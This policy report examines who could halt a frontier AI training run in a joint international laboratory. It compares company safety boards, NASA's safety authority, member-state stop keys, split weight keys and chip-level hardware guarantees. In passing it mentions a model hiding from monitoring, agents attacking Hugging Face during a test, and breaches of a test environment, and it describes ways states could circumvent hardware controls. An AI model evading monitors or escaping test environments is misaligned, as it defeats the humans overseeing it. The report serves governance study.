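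Two days is quick for an international body but would be far too slow for a first stop on a training run. A director who only has to confirm or lift a stop already in force could take about that long, although each extra day would cost millions of dollars if the machines stood idle.

The measures did not stop the company's work. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Notification of immediate measures of a temporary nature* (2023), they called on the protesters to stay at least 500 metres from the ship and on those aboard not to interfere with it. Lodge had used a power meant for environmental emergencies, mainly to protect the exploration from protesters trying to obstruct it.

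The Dutch government, whose flag the Greenpeace ship flew, objected that the regulation did not cover these events. Lodge replied in the International Seabed Authority's *Second Report on the Immediate Measures of the Secretary-General of the Authority* (2024). He argued that in an emergency he has no time for a full investigation, so he must act on the evidence as it first appears and has discretion over what measures to take. He cited the risk of a collision far from any help. He also said the Authority had obligations to the company and might be liable if it broke them.

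The measures had little effect. Greenpeace refused to comply, as Thaler (2024) recounts in *What I'm watching for at this month's ISA meeting*, and a Dutch court upheld its right to protest but ordered the activists off the ship. Thaler, an ocean scientist, argues that the regulation gives the secretary-general authority only over mining contractors. On 4 December Lodge told the council that his measures had been insufficient, and Greenpeace left the same day. The council discussed protest at sea at its March 2024 session, according to IISD's *ISA Council Adds New Elements to Negotiate for Deep-sea Mining Regulations* (2024). The 90 days had run out about three weeks earlier.

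A joint laboratory could avoid some of this by limiting the director's emergency power to stopping the laboratory's own work, so that nobody can use it to keep a run going or to silence people who object to the run. The council would also need to be able to meet within days, since otherwise an emergency measure can begin and end without a vote by the members.

### Pressure on the director

The director answers to the council for progress, so a director who has just asked for billions of euros has a reason to wait for better evidence before stopping the run that the money paid for. Lodge's reference to the Authority's liability shows that the interests of the work can enter an emergency decision even when the person deciding is also thinking about safety.

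A large member may privately pressure the director by threatening to withdraw money or chips, or to block a second term. A single fixed term would remove only the threat to block a second term. Members can also quickly lose trust in an international body, whether or not anyone has applied pressure. Months before the Greenpeace protest, Germany and Costa Rica were among the Seabed Authority members complaining that its secretariat was not neutral, according to The Rio Times.

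The director may also come from a state that has its own AI programme and competes with other members. Even if the director decides honestly, those rivals may suspect that a halt is meant to help the programme at home, or that a risky run continues because the director's government wants the results. A deputy from a rival state could co-sign each decision, and both could send the evidence to every member at the same time. The laboratory could preserve this evidence as CERN does at its collider, where the main systems automatically freeze their recent data whenever the beam stops, before anyone can choose what to keep.

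### When the director refuses to stop

A director with the power to stop a run can also decide not to use it. The Seabed Authority's rule requires the secretary-general to act on serious incidents, but the secretary-general still judges whether an incident is serious enough, so the rule does little to compel someone who is reluctant. Refusals are also harder to notice than halts, because a halt produces an order and a notice to the council, while a refusal may leave only an unanswered email. The laboratory could require the director to record each refusal and report it to the council as promptly as a halt.

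A stronger remedy is to let several people each start a provisional halt, which lapses after a fixed time unless a higher body confirms it. The shift leader, the head of security, the head of safety and the director could each do this without the others' agreement. The collider already works this way, since any one of its inputs can end the beam.

Suppose that each person with the power to stop a run would fail to stop a dangerous one three times in ten. If only the director has that power, the laboratory misses 30% of dangerous runs. If three people have it and judge separately, the laboratory misses 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Sharing the power also causes more false alarms, because any one nervous person can stop safe work, but half an hour of idle machines seems much less harmful than a break-in at another company.

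The calculation optimistically assumes that the holders make mistakes independently. If all three watch the same monitoring screen and the model has found a way to hide from it, they will all miss the danger. Giving them different sources of information would help. For example, the head of security could watch network traffic while the head of safety reads samples of the model's reasoning.

The power to halt a run also means little if the director can lift every halt a minute later. At the collider, the beam cannot return until the operators have signed off on the data from the last stop, and if the automatic analysis finds a critical problem, only a protection expert can release the machine. A joint laboratory could likewise require a second signature before the director lifts somebody else's halt. But the shift leader, the head of security and the head of safety all work for the director,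 so the director may easily get a signature from any of them.

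## An internal safety board with power to halt

A safety board outside the director's line of command could order halts and provide an independent second signature for lifting a halt. It would act more slowly than an operator, so it would mainly be useful after a halt, for keeping the run suspended for days or weeks while the director and the member states want results.

In the blueprint by Petropoulos and colleagues, the Scaling and Deployment Board advises and audits but has no explicit power to stop a run. Some AI companies have given their own bodies stronger powers, and their record is the closest thing to a test of an internal safety board with power to halt.

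### OpenAI's two safety bodies

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group includes staff from several departments. It judges how risky a model is and whether the safeguards are good enough, then advises the company's leaders, according to an update for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025). The Safety and Security Committee, a higher-ranking group of directors set up in May 2024, can delay a major release until the company deals with its concerns.

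OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 made this committee more independent, at least on paper. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the plan, and both secured conditions before it went ahead. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's nonprofit keeps control of the corporation. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee stays with the nonprofit and can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

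Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, told Fortune (2025) that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but would not say whether it had ever stopped one. Testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that opposed the restructuring, calls this testimony encouraging in a critical review, though the public still does not know when or why the committee stepped in.

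Both delays concerned releases. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a committee that controls only releases might never have discussed it. Not For Private Gain notes that the committee has a wider right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security, but OpenAI has not published the contract language or explained which decisions the right covers. It is also unclear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier breaches of the test environment.

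OpenAI has since added checks before release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires one safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before it moves from there to the public. These decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee, so a model can apparently pass without either body approving it. Reviews between stages also do not address a run that goes wrong during a stage.

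The written rules have gaps too. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which as of September 2026 had not been updated since April 2025, requires the company to stop developing a model once it reaches the critical level of dangerous ability. In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with a California law, SB 53, and the EU's code of practice for AI. Not For Private Gain points out that this newer document omits the stopping rule and mostly covers models in use outside the company. Yet it is the one OpenAI can be penalized under SB 53 for breaching. The older framework also named no safeguards for critical models when OpenAI put Astra in that category, so a board that could only enforce written rules would have had no standard to hold Astra to.

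### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This commitment explicitly covered training, unlike the known powers of OpenAI's committee.

Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0 in February 2026. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer.

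Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which give its reasons for continuing. They cover both overall risk and marginal risk, which is the risk Anthropic adds to what other developers already cause. If the case for going ahead relies partly on marginal risk, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The two bodies can therefore refuse when refusal is most needed, which is when the company thinks the danger is high but expects others to cause it anyway.

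Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, also has rules on outside reviewers for the Risk Reports, including how Anthropic selects them and what access they get. A reviewer's criticism may embarrass the company but does not require it to halt training.

Anthropic can still rewrite its own policy. A joint laboratory could put its board's powers in the founding treaty, where neither the director nor the staff could remove them. The members could still agree to amend the treaty, and they would be tempted to do so as soon as a rival caught up, for the same reason Anthropic dropped its pledge.

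### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

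None of these people has explicit power to stop a run, although a committee that must ensure problems are fixed might insist on a pause. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method, so one company's auditor could pass what another's would fail. In June Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, treats the accord as a move in the opposite direction.

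On 3 December, the signatories agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month, but would only "aim to" have a board committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The committees could therefore go four months after the signing without meeting.

If a joint laboratory hired one of these companies to run its training, the company's own committee would still owe its duties to the company. The laboratory's safety board would need a contract that let it give orders directly to the company's staff.

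Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a laboratory, where they could notice trouble earlier than an auditor who only reads reports. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). It is unclear whether an evaluator could do anything about an alarming run except report it.

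The table shows what each body can stop. The last column is partly inference, because the companies have published few of the relevant terms.

| Body | Release | Training run or internal test | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advises | Advises | Company leaders |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can halt | Possibly, under unpublished terms | Nonprofit's board, presumably |
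| Anthropic's board and trust | Can refuse approval if marginal risk is part of the case | Same | Nobody, but Anthropic can rewrite the policy |
| Board committees under the accord | No express power | No express power | Each company's full board, presumably |
| Embedded evaluators | No announced power | No announced power | The host company |

### Experts or national delegates

A safety board is independent only if the people it might stop cannot choose or dismiss its members. OpenAI's committee falls short of this standard. Its members belong to the nonprofit's board, but in September 2026 Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the corporation's board. The terms with Delaware required at least one more such director within a year of the restructuring. OpenAI had meanwhile appointed two new directors to both boards, who each run a company that is a significant OpenAI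 customer. The nonprofit also gains when products sell, because it owns a stake in the corporation worth almost $200 billion, by Not For Private Gain's figures.

In a joint laboratory the director should have no part in choosing the board. The council could choose it instead, but a majority there could appoint members who would never halt a run, or replace members the first time they halted one. Long single terms would help, as would a rule that the council can remove a member only for serious misconduct and never while that member's halt is in force.

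The board's members could be independent experts or delegates of the member states. Experts can better judge a strange test result, and they have less reason to call a strategic halt. But most people who understand frontier training runs have worked for a leading company or hope to. Experts also have nationalities, so rivals may suspect their halts just as they might suspect the director's.

A board of delegates would give every government someone it trusts in the room, but delegates take instructions, so the board would soon repeat the council's disputes. Small states might also send diplomats who cannot follow the evidence. Forethought's design has nine founding members, so a nine-seat board would almost certainly end up with one national from each, whatever its rules said about independence. A board of five experts could not so easily become a set of delegations. States without a national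 on it could send observers, who would see the same evidence and could speak but not vote.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a paper on military uses of AI, argues that the communities most exposed to harm should have as much decision-making power as technical experts. On a joint laboratory's board, this could mean seats for people from non-member countries, who would bear some of the risk of an accident but have no vote in the council. These board members would have little stake in the contest between member states, but they might halt work simply because their own countries gain nothing from it.

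### What the board can see

The members of OpenAI's committee are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. The Delaware terms give the nonprofit access to the corporation's tools and employees, but access is of little use to people who do not know what to ask. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the warning in June reached only the people on call.

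A joint laboratory's board would need a few full-time engineers of its own, who read the monitoring data directly and can question any member of staff. Every serious alert should reach them automatically. If the director's office chose which alerts to forward, the board would learn only of the dangers the director already took seriously.

Some of the evidence will be secret. One state's intelligence service may learn that thieves are about to steal the weights but be unable to reveal how it knows. A contractor may refuse to show its training methods to a board member who used to work for a competitor. Detailed results from a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon are themselves dangerous, so the laboratory will want few people to read them.

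If only members with the right security clearance see the evidence, they in effect decide for everyone. When a member votes for a halt but cannot say why, the others cannot tell a real warning from a strategic halt. The board could ask a cleared examiner from a state that both sides trust to read the material and report whether it supports a halt. Similarly, in some British national security cases, a lawyer with clearance sees evidence that the person concerned may not. But the examiner could not explain the answer, so the other members would have to take it on trust.

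Sometimes the laboratory can avoid the problem by testing the claim. If a government says secretly that the model can break into a certain kind of system, staff can test the model on such a system without learning where the tip came from. The board could allow secret evidence to support a provisional halt of a few days, long enough to run the test, and require evidence that all its members can see for a longer halt.

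Secrecy also makes it hard to judge how well the board is working. Kolter cited confidentiality when he declined to say whether his committee had held up a release, and the two delays became public only because of a lawsuit. A joint laboratory could at least tell all its members how many halts the board had considered, how many it had ordered and how long each had lasted.

### How much evidence a halt needs

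Requiring a danger to be more likely than not before acting, as boards often do, would be far too strict for a training run. In the earlier example of 100,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each, a week's full halt wastes $33.6 million. Suppose continuing risks a $5 billion accident that the halt would certainly prevent. The halt is then worthwhile if the chance of the accident exceeds 33.6 ÷ 5,000, or about 0.7%. If lost time against competitors made the halt ten times as expensive, the break-even chance would still be under 7%.

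Nobody can tell a 0.7% chance from a 0.2% one by looking at a log file, so the board needs standards based on what it can observe. For a short halt, it might be enough that staff cannot explain how a model got access to something. To keep the run halted for weeks, the board could require its own engineers to reproduce the problem or find a specific flaw in the safeguards.

The board also has to settle who bears the burden of proof. If the board must prove danger, the laboratory can avoid a halt by delaying data. Requiring the laboratory to prove safety could let a suspicious board keep work halted indefinitely, because no test rules out every failure. The board could reasonably bear the burden when it orders a halt, and the laboratory once the halt is in force, since laboratory staff hold most of the evidence. Thresholds set in advance make decisions more predictable, but the Delaware terms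 sensibly let OpenAI's committee act below them, because a model may be dangerous in a way the thresholds don't cover.

### NASA's attempt to separate safety from schedule

NASA has tried to give engineers authority independent of the managers responsible for cost and schedule. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

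The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam. The shuttle programme was responsible for safety, cost and schedule at once, and the safety staff depended on it for funding. The Board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the technical requirements and decide every request to waive them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

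NASA adopted a weaker version. It first gave formal authority to selected engineers under its chief engineer. Michael Griffin, who took over as head of NASA in April 2005, soon replaced that arrangement with a system that runs largely through the agency's field centres. Under this system, engineers can object to a project manager's decision and take the dispute to the next level up. But NASA's rules for spaceflight projects have allowed the manager to proceed "at risk" during the dispute, provided people at the next level know.

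An outside task group reviewing NASA's preparations for the next flight concluded in 2005 that the agency had not fully met three of the fifteen recommendations due before launch. Discovery flew that July anyway, and a large piece of foam came off its tank without hitting the shuttle. Seven members of the task group wrote separately that NASA's leaders had often failed to set achievable expectations or hold people accountable.

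The separated roles were tested in June 2006, when the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching Discovery again until engineers had redesigned more of the foam on the tank. Griffin overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and that waiting would put later flights under more schedule pressure. Discovery returned safely, though one safe flight does not show that the risk was worth taking. The two officials could state their objection openly, which the engineers of 2003 had found much harder, but they could not stop the launch.

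A joint laboratory could reverse NASA's default and keep work stopped during an appeal, because an AI model using tools might act before the appeal is decided. The director could ask the council to lift the board's order but could not lift it alone.

### Whether binding vetoes work better than advice

Sahoo and colleagues argue that advice fails in AI governance because nobody has both the authority and the duty to stop a harmful use, so universities, funders and companies can document the risk and carry on. They propose giving institutions a legally protected veto, with triggers defined in advance, collective decisions, a right of appeal and protection against retaliation. These are good features for a safety board, but it is less clear that the paper shows vetoes work.

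Sahoo and colleagues' mathematical model assumes most of its conclusion, because it sets the enforceable share of responsibility to 100% when there is a veto. Without a veto, the model spreads responsibility over n people or offices, each with a probability α of coordinating with the others, and the enforceable share is αⁿ⁻¹ ÷ n. This is about 13% with the default values of six offices and α = 0.95.

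In the model, institutions without a veto weigh the advantage they gain from military work against the prestige and cost of holding back, and the default values lead all of them to a restraint level of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a veto, restraint is whatever value the modeller enters. The share of harm prevented is documentation multiplied by enforceability and restraint. With full documentation, this is 0.13 × 0.15, or about 2%, without a veto, and 90% with a veto if the modeller enters a restraint level of 0.9.

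A real board might miss the danger or hesitate to use its power. If it blocked what it should in only three cases out of ten, the model would give 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%. That is still much better than 2%, but the modeller chose the numbers behind this gain rather than measuring them.

The historical cases are more informative, but they do not show whether binding power works better than advice. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a violation, but Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot impose sanctions and that powerful states can shield themselves or their allies in the UN Security Council. Export controls are closer to a veto, since a company needs a government licence to sell certain technology abroad, but the government is outside the company. The nearest match is the institutional review board, a committee that must approve American medical research on human subjects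 and can halt a study under way. Sahoo and colleagues credit these boards with making abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which doctors withheld treatment from Black men for decades, much rarer. But public outrage and new federal rules came at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the veto contributed. They also concede that some boards lack expertise or are influenced by the institution they are supposed to check.

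The AI and engineering cases are just as mixed. Kolter's committee got the delays it asked for, and CERN's managers almost always accept their expert panel's recommendations on beam intensity. NASA's officials objected clearly and were overruled. Anthropic made a firm commitment and then withdrew it. Advice seems to work when the people receiving it fear the same accident and lose little by waiting, while a binding order matters most when they want to continue. A joint laboratory racing a rival would often want to continue, which is a reason to make the board's orders binding even though the paper's evidence for doing so is thin.

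Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to study real veto decisions. Their veto applies to the transfer and deployment of research, and expressly not to inquiry or publication. A training run does not fit neatly into either category, because it is research that can cause harm before anyone decides to deploy the result.

Their argument also requires somebody to identify a credible risk before the veto does anything. At OpenAI in June 2026, the people on call had the evidence but saw no need to stop. A board with an absolute veto would have helped that day only if the alert had reached it and its members had read the evidence differently.

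## A stop key for each member state

The operators, director and safety board of a joint laboratory would work closely together and read much of the same evidence, so they could all misjudge a warning, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June. A member state may therefore want its own right to stop the work. A single-member halt is a rule that lets any member state do this without persuading the laboratory's staff or the other members. To use this right quickly, the state would also need a stop key, meaning a switch, a cryptographic key or some other technical means of stopping the computers.

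### Halts, vetoes and renewals

One state can hold up a laboratory in several ways, and people tend to call all of them vetoes. Under a single-member halt, work continues until any one state orders it to stop. Under a veto over rules, one state can keep the others from changing what the laboratory may do, but work continues under the old rules. Under unanimous renewal, permission to work expires at fixed times unless every state renews it, so one state can stop everything by not answering.

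| Rule | What one state can do | What happens if it never responds |
|---|---|---|
| Single-member halt | Stop the work | Work continues |
| Veto over rules | Block a change of rules | Work continues under the old rules |
| Unanimous renewal | Stop the work at the next renewal | Work stops at the next renewal |

The last column matters because governments fall, hold elections and lose keys. A halt that requires an order also leaves a record of who stopped the work and when. A missing renewal might be a refusal or a server failure, so a state that wanted to obstruct the work could withhold its renewal and blame a server failure.

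### Forethought's kill switches

Forethought would place half of its project's computers in the United States and half in the other eight founding countries. In its note, Forethought does not say whether one founder's leader could use the kill switches without the others, but it concedes that the United States might not accept the arrangement, which suggests that one leader could.

The power of a stop key would be out of proportion to the members' votes. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide any ordinary question by itself. The other founders would share 15%, or just under 2% each on average. A state with 2% of the votes could not pass or block any council decision on its own, but it could shut down the project with its stop key.

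Heads of government, like the council, would be too slow in an emergency. A prime minister would need someone to explain the alert before deciding, possibly in the middle of the night. So each state would need to authorize a duty officer near the machines to act, and that officer would need to see the monitoring data.

Forethought's softer variant, which it credits to Lukas Finnveden, gives each founder a fixed share of the chips. A founder could destroy its own share at any time if it thought other countries were breaking the agreement. The note does not set the shares. If the project had 100,000 chips, with half belonging to the United States and the rest divided equally among eight other founders, each of the eight would have 6,250. Destroying them would remove about 6% of the computing power, and staff could probably restart the run from a checkpoint on the remaining chips. At an assumed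 $30,000 a chip, the founder would have destroyed $187.5 million of hardware to cause a short delay.

So only the United States could stop most of the work alone under this variant, though several smaller founders acting together could slow it considerably. Destroying chips also seems the wrong response to a safety alarm, because a false alarm would destroy as many as a real one. The variant is better suited to punishing a partner who cheats. Letting each founder switch off its chips instead would make a mistake much less damaging, although the same 6% limit would apply.

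### Splitting the key to the weights

Forethought would also encrypt the model weights and give each founding member a part. It suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing, which splits a secret so that a chosen number of holders can recover it together and any smaller group learns nothing about it.

Suppose the key that unlocks the weights is the number 7, and any two of three states should be able to recover it. A trusted program picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line y = 7 + 5x. It gives state A the line's height at x = 1, which is 12, state B the height at x = 2, which is 17, and state C the height at x = 3, which is 22. If A and C combine their numbers, they find that the line rises by 10 over two steps, or 5 per step. Subtracting 5 from A's 12 gives the key, 7. A alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through its one point can have any height at x = 0. Real systems use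 enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock.

Two points determine a straight line, so a line gives a rule of two. A curve that takes three points to determine gives a rule of three, and so on. Under such a k-of-n rule, an action needs at least k of n parties, so n − k + 1 parties must refuse to block it. If Forethought's nine founders needed all nine shares, one refusal would keep the weights locked. If they needed six, it would take four refusals.

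This arrangement controls whether anyone can unlock stored weights, but it cannot stop a run already under way. The chips need the unlocked weights during training, so withholding a share halfway through has no effect until staff suspend the run and lock the weights again. Whoever combines the shares could also keep a copy of the key. If the laboratory requires all nine shares and one government loses its share, nobody can recover the model unless somebody kept a backup.

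### Chips that need signatures

A run under way could be stopped if the chips themselves checked whether they still had permission to continue. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes a way to do this, known as flexHEG. Each AI chip would have a small extra processor, called a guarantee processor, that monitors the chip and can enforce rules on it. A secure enclosure would protect both against physical tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) keeps the two parts separate, partly so that different parties could design and make them.

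*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how several states could control the rules on such chips. A small group of major states or blocs would act as approvers, and the manufacturer would build their public keys into each processor. The chips would accept a new set of rules only if every approver had signed it. Smaller states could share one approver's role. The proposal covers chips worldwide, but a joint laboratory could use the same arrangement in its own data centres.

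If every member must approve a restriction before it takes effect, each has a veto over the rules. This favours members that are willing to take risks, because the member least worried about the danger decides how strict the rules are. Letting any single member halt a training run has the opposite effect, because the most worried member decides when work stops. Two treaties that both give each state "a veto" could therefore lead to very different levels of caution.

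Aarne and Petrie also give each update an expiry date, for example three months after release. If no new update arrives by then, the chips lock. This is meant to make everyone install the latest rules and repairs, since otherwise a state could keep running old rules that suited it better. But it also turns a veto over rules into a power to stop work, because an approver can refuse to sign the next update and let the current one expire.

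### One signature as a hostage

Suppose A, B and C are the approvers and the current rules expire on 1 April. In March, A says that it will sign the next update only if it gets a larger share of the profits. B and C can either give in or let every chip lock when the rules expire. A's own chips would lock too, which makes the threat less believable if A needs them as much as the others do. Aarne and Petrie point out that the threat is much more dangerous if A has secretly found a way round the rules on its own chips. A could then disable everyone else's chips by refusing to sign, and keep using its own.

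One proposal would let a fraction of the approvers extend the old rules when the whole group cannot agree on new ones. The size of that fraction would determine how many refusals it takes to lock the chips.

| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Refusals that lock the chips, with three approvers | Refusals that lock the chips, with nine approvers |
|---|---|---|
| One | Three | Nine |
| A majority | Two | Five |
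| All | One | One |

With three approvers and majority rule, A can no longer coerce the others alone, but any two states can coerce the third. A and B could refuse to extend approval until C shared its technology. They would also be unable to use their own chips, so the threat would work best if C depended on the chips most. Some people might welcome this, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, because it could force a reckless state to accept stricter safety rules or share the benefits more fairly.

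If a single signature is enough to extend the rules, no approver can block the others by refusing to sign, but any approver can cheat. Suppose all three sign a stricter update after discovering a new danger. C then secretly signs an extension of the old rules and keeps using them in some of its data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a newer update exists.

Aarne and Petrie offer three partial remedies. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes cheating harder but brings back the hostage problem. Chips could report which rules they are running and block a return to old ones, but C could move some of its chips to a secret site and claim they were lost in transit. Each approver could also keep its signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature and will not sign two conflicting updates, but this needs more research. Cheating should be easier to catch in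 a joint laboratory than in a worldwide scheme, because the laboratory's chips are in a few known buildings where staff from other members could check them.

### Expiry dates and emergencies

A three-month expiry period is far too long for an emergency. If a danger appears at a random point in that period, a state that responds by withholding its signature will wait six weeks on average for the chips to lock.

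Shortening the renewal period makes accidental stops more likely. Suppose nine states each have to renew the permission every hour, using automatic systems that each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. All nine renewals will arrive on time in about 99.1% of hours (0.999⁹), so the run will stop by accident roughly once every five days. A grace period would make these stops rarer, but it would also lengthen the wait in an emergency. It would be simpler for the chips to stop at once when they receive a signed order from any one member, and otherwise keep running until the permission expires. The expiry date could then be weeks away and serve mainly to keep the rules current.

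### What a fallback allows

Aarne and Petrie would make the lock less strict with a baseline ruleset, a fixed set of rules that chips return to when their current rules expire. Under it, chips in a small enough cluster could run anything, and larger clusters might be able to keep running models that the approvers had already cleared. They compare the ruleset to a bill of rights because no later update could take these uses away.

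With a fallback, a refusal to sign would stop frontier research but might leave hospitals and businesses able to use existing models. A state would therefore gain much less leverage by refusing. The approvers might not need a separate way to extend old rules, and states might more easily accept a k-of-n vote on new ones. Aarne and Petrie still doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely, and they expect the baseline to be very hard to build into early versions.

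A permissive fallback could also let the dangerous part of the work continue. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running a test, which needs far less computing than training a frontier model. A fallback that limited only the size of a job might have allowed that test. In a joint laboratory, the fallback should probably permit only models that the members have already cleared, without tools for reaching outside systems.

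### When stopping needs everyone's consent

A different arrangement makes it very hard to stop the chips. Each device needs an operating licence, a signed permission that expires unless renewed, but any one of several major states can sign it. A device would stop only if all of them refused. Aarne and Petrie propose this to protect against abuse, so that no government could on its own switch off the chips of a user it disliked.

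For a joint laboratory's training runs, such a rule would protect the work better than it would protect the public. If eight of nine members thought a run was dangerous, the ninth could keep it going by renewing the licence. The rule might still be good for models that customers already rely on, because a sudden shutdown could do harm and the members have had time to test them.

Aarne and Petrie also describe the reverse, a mutual veto in which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing. They expect states to use it rarely. It would mainly help states that are behind persuade those ahead to slow down or share their technology, so the reason for a halt may have nothing to do with safety. They also mention a narrower veto on only new kinds of frontier training run, which would interfere less with ordinary work but be harder to build.

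### Approving each large run

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) considers sharing control over the start of a run. Several parties, which could be regulators, independent auditors or an international body, would hold a "start switch", and modified chips would begin a job only when every party had signed it. The paper describes the idea as speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme circumstances.

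The precedent for these stop keys is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until several authorised people unlock it. The comparison is useful because neither system can run when a required authorisation is missing. But the people who unlock a weapon normally answer to one government, so the links are better evidence that the engineering works than that rival states could share the codes.

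The laboratory could turn a signature at the start into a power to stop by dividing a run into stages and requiring new signatures before each one. A 13-week run with weekly stages would require 117 signatures from nine members. The members would know more at each later stage than at the start, but any one of them could end the run by not signing, as under unanimous renewal.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes three other ways to share control over a model: splitting the model itself among several parties, encrypting it so that reading its results requires everyone's private key, and running it inside protected areas of a chip. It notes that little work exists on the splitting method and calls the chip version hypothetical.

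Software for shared control of an ordinary computing service is more developed. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (2023) describes a system in which consortium members propose changes and vote on them, and the software carries out those that pass. The voting rules are themselves a program, called a constitution. By default, a strict majority can pass any proposal, including one to change the constitution. In a nine-member laboratory that kept this default, five members could vote to delete the other four members' stop keys. A treaty that gave each state a stop key would therefore need to require that state's consent to remove it.

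### What exists today

No chip can yet do most of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and puts shared cryptographic control of training runs in the last category. Nobody has built a prototype, and it is unclear how to manage the keys, how much delay the approvals would add, or what should happen when one signatory does not respond. Ansari places flexHEG and built-in off switches one step closer to deployable, as plausible ideas that still need research and development.

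The most detailed design for an off switch, which Ansari credits to Petrie, would put thousands of small security blocks across each chip. Each block would control a circuit that the chip needs and stop it when a licence expired. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A milder scheme would slow a chip to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expired. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, which suggests that licences of this general kind are commercially practical.

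Protecting the switch from a determined government is harder. Nvidia's H100 can already prove to an outsider that it is running approved software. But according to Ansari, the protected mode that does this did not yet work across many chips at once, and a frontier run uses thousands. FlexHEG co-author David Dalrymple, known as davidad, divides the remaining work into six problems, not all of which are solved. Ansari thinks the realistic aim is hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, backed by inspections, rather than hardware that nobody can break.

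States would also have to trust whoever made the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each make one, and that every device would contain both and lock if the two processors disagreed. Neither bloc could then secretly loosen the rules. But either bloc could presumably build its processor to disagree on command, which would give it a hidden stop key.

Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in metering would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. A joint laboratory could adopt them before they became widespread, because it would only need enough for its own data centres. They would still come too late for the European laboratory's start in 2027.

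Governments and companies are introducing location tracking rather than stop keys. Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips a customer has and where they are. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

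The US Congress is considering a Chip Security Act that would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and tell the government if they suspected that the chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act would not allow anyone to disable a chip. Representative Bill Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require licences to operate advanced processors, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). If a US agency issued those licences, a single government might hold the first working stop key for AI chips, and that key might also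 work on chips in other countries' data centres.

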